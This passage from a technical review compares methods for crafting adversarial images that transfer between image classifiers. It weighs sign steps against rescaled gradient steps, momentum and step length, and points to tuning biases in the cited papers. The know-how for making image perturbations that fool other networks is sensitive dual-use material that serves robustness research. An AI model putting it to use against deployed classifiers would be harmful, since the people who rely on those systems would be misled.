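| All four, defended targets | 10.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| All four with momentum, ordinary targets | 56.6 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| All four with momentum, defended targets | 21.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

Without momentum, the fixed-scale attack beats the sign attack by about 10 points on ordinary targets. With momentum, the fixed-scale attack is about a point worse than the sign attack on those targets and three points better on defended ones. Sign steps with momentum transfer better than either replacement for the sign step does without momentum.

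The paper's average improvements are harder to interpret. The abstract gives 9.5 points for untargeted transfer attacks, while the introduction gives 11.3 points on ordinary targets and 7.0 on defended ones, so the abstract may combine the two kinds of target. For attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, the abstract reports an average improvement of 12.7 points and a maximum of 15.1 against defended networks. According to the results section, those are white-box figures for the source networks, and the average improvement on the unseen target was 8.3 points.

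The comparison also favours the adaptive-scale attack because Cheng and colleagues tuned it more. They tried more than 500 values of $K$ with Inception-v3 as the source and chose the best using success rates on the same target networks reported in the results. They left the sign attack's step at the conventional one tenth of the budget.

### How much of the budget the sign attack used

That convention matters because ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ move a pixel to the limit only if they all have the same sign. Cheng and colleagues report average L2 norms of 20.8 for the sign attack, 18.7 for the fixed-scale attack and 36.3 for the adaptive-scale attack. They don't give the units, but the norms are plausible if pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a corner of the cube is at an L2 distance of 65 from the original image.

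On that reading, the sign attack's changes had a root mean square of about 5.1 grey levels out of a permitted 16. Choosing every sign at random at every step would give the same figure, $16/\sqrt{10} \approx 5.1$. A great many signs must therefore have flipped and cancelled earlier steps, although they weren't random, since the attack worked. The linear example, where the sign attack ends at the best corner, describes this attack poorly.

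These norms support one of the two versions much more than the other. The fixed-scale attack transferred better with a perturbation about 10% smaller, so its advantage comes from direction, not size. The adaptive-scale attack made changes 74% larger than the sign attack's, which probably explains part of its success. (The table of norms gives $K$ as 12,000, apparently a misprint for 120,000, since the lower value would send most pixels to their limits almost at once.)

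Momentum makes the signs steadier, so the sign attack uses more of its budget. The Euclidean norm of its perturbation rises to 46.9, and the fixed-scale attack's rises to 35.7. The fixed-scale attack does nearly as well as the sign attack on ordinary targets, with a perturbation 24% smaller. This helps if Euclidean length matters to the attacker, but not if the only limit is on each pixel.

The sign attack's success on another classifier depends heavily on the number and length of its steps. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked Inception-v3 with perturbations from a ResNet-50 under the same budget of 16/255. The plain sign attack succeeded on 37.1% of pictures with two steps, 18.5% with ten and 15.5% with twenty. Each step is the budget divided by the number of steps, so an attack with fewer steps also takes longer ones. Going from ten steps to two gained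 18.6 points, about as much as the adaptive-scale attack gained over sign steps in Cheng and colleagues' test. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but a ten-step sign attack is a weak baseline for transfer.

Longer steps reduce cancellation, so the perturbation stays larger. Another common explanation among researchers is that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the source classifier. Varying the step length while keeping the number of steps at ten would help separate the two explanations.

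### Other replacements for the sign

Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues argue in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?* that the signs of small derivatives are unreliable. Their first method caps large derivatives at a threshold, then divides by the mean absolute value so that each step changes pixels by the same average amount as a sign step. It usually worked best without the cap, as a normalised gradient step. In attacks aimed at a chosen class, average success on an unseen network rose from 0.8% to 5.0%, compared with 3.5% for sign steps with momentum.

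All three attacks had the same L-infinity budget, but their steps differed in L2 length. Matching the average change makes a gradient step longer than a sign step by a factor of 1/alignment, or about 1.7 if the alignment is 0.6. The final perturbations were closer in size, with average changes of 3.8 and 3.2 grey levels. The normalised gradient did slightly better than the momentum attack, and its changes were much less visible than the momentum attack's, which averaged 9.8 grey levels.

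In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2022) use logarithms to compress the differences in size between derivatives instead of removing them. They also average the gradient over 13 nearby points at every step, so their attack computes 13 gradients for every one the sign attack computes. When adversarial examples were transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the success rate was 83.5%, compared with 44.3% for the sign attack under the same L-infinity budget. But when both attacks used the same sampling and the same random changes to the input picture, rescaling added only about two percentage points.

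*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provides a better controlled comparison. They multiply the gradient by a constant chosen on separate validation images and keep the L-infinity budget unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with momentum and a budget of 8/255, average success on seven unseen networks rose from 85.8% to 89.6%. The root mean square change fell slightly, from 5.84 to 5.75 grey levels, so a larger perturbation cannot explain the improvement. They did not report a similar search over the sign attack's step length, so part of the 3.8-point gain may come from tuning.

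Yuan and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiment. It relies on earlier evidence that perturbations transfer better when the effect of changing one pixel depends less on changes to the others. They prove that this dependence grows with the constant that multiplies the gradient, and then treat the sign attack as a gradient attack with a very large constant. The proof ignores clipping and the change of direction caused by taking the sign. The argument would imply that ever smaller steps transfer better, but the small perturbations Liu and colleagues tested hardly transferred.

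They also trained a small network to choose the multiplier for each picture. With only one source classifier, training drove the multipliers as high as possible, which raised success on the source but sharply reduced transfer. They therefore used one classifier to compute the gradient and another to evaluate the result.

Tao and colleagues let the multiplier on each pixel's accumulated gradient fall from step to step but never rise, so each pixel's steps get smaller as its accumulated gradient shrinks. With a ResNet-50 as the source, this raised the momentum attack's average success on six unseen networks from 35.2% to 39.4%. The budget and the number of steps were the same, but Tao and colleagues searched for the best step-size factor between 2 and 4 for their own method and left the baselines at their standard settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*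 (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, also defines the iterative sign attack with the conventional step of $\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps.

The new rule does not always help. Adding it to MEF, a stronger momentum attack, lowered success on one vision transformer from 65.3% to 58.7%. Adding it to OPS, which applies random transformations to the picture at each step, raised average success across six networks from 95.6% to 96.5%. Plain sign steps reached only 20.4% on the same networks, so these transformations affect transfer far more than the choice between the sign and its replacement.
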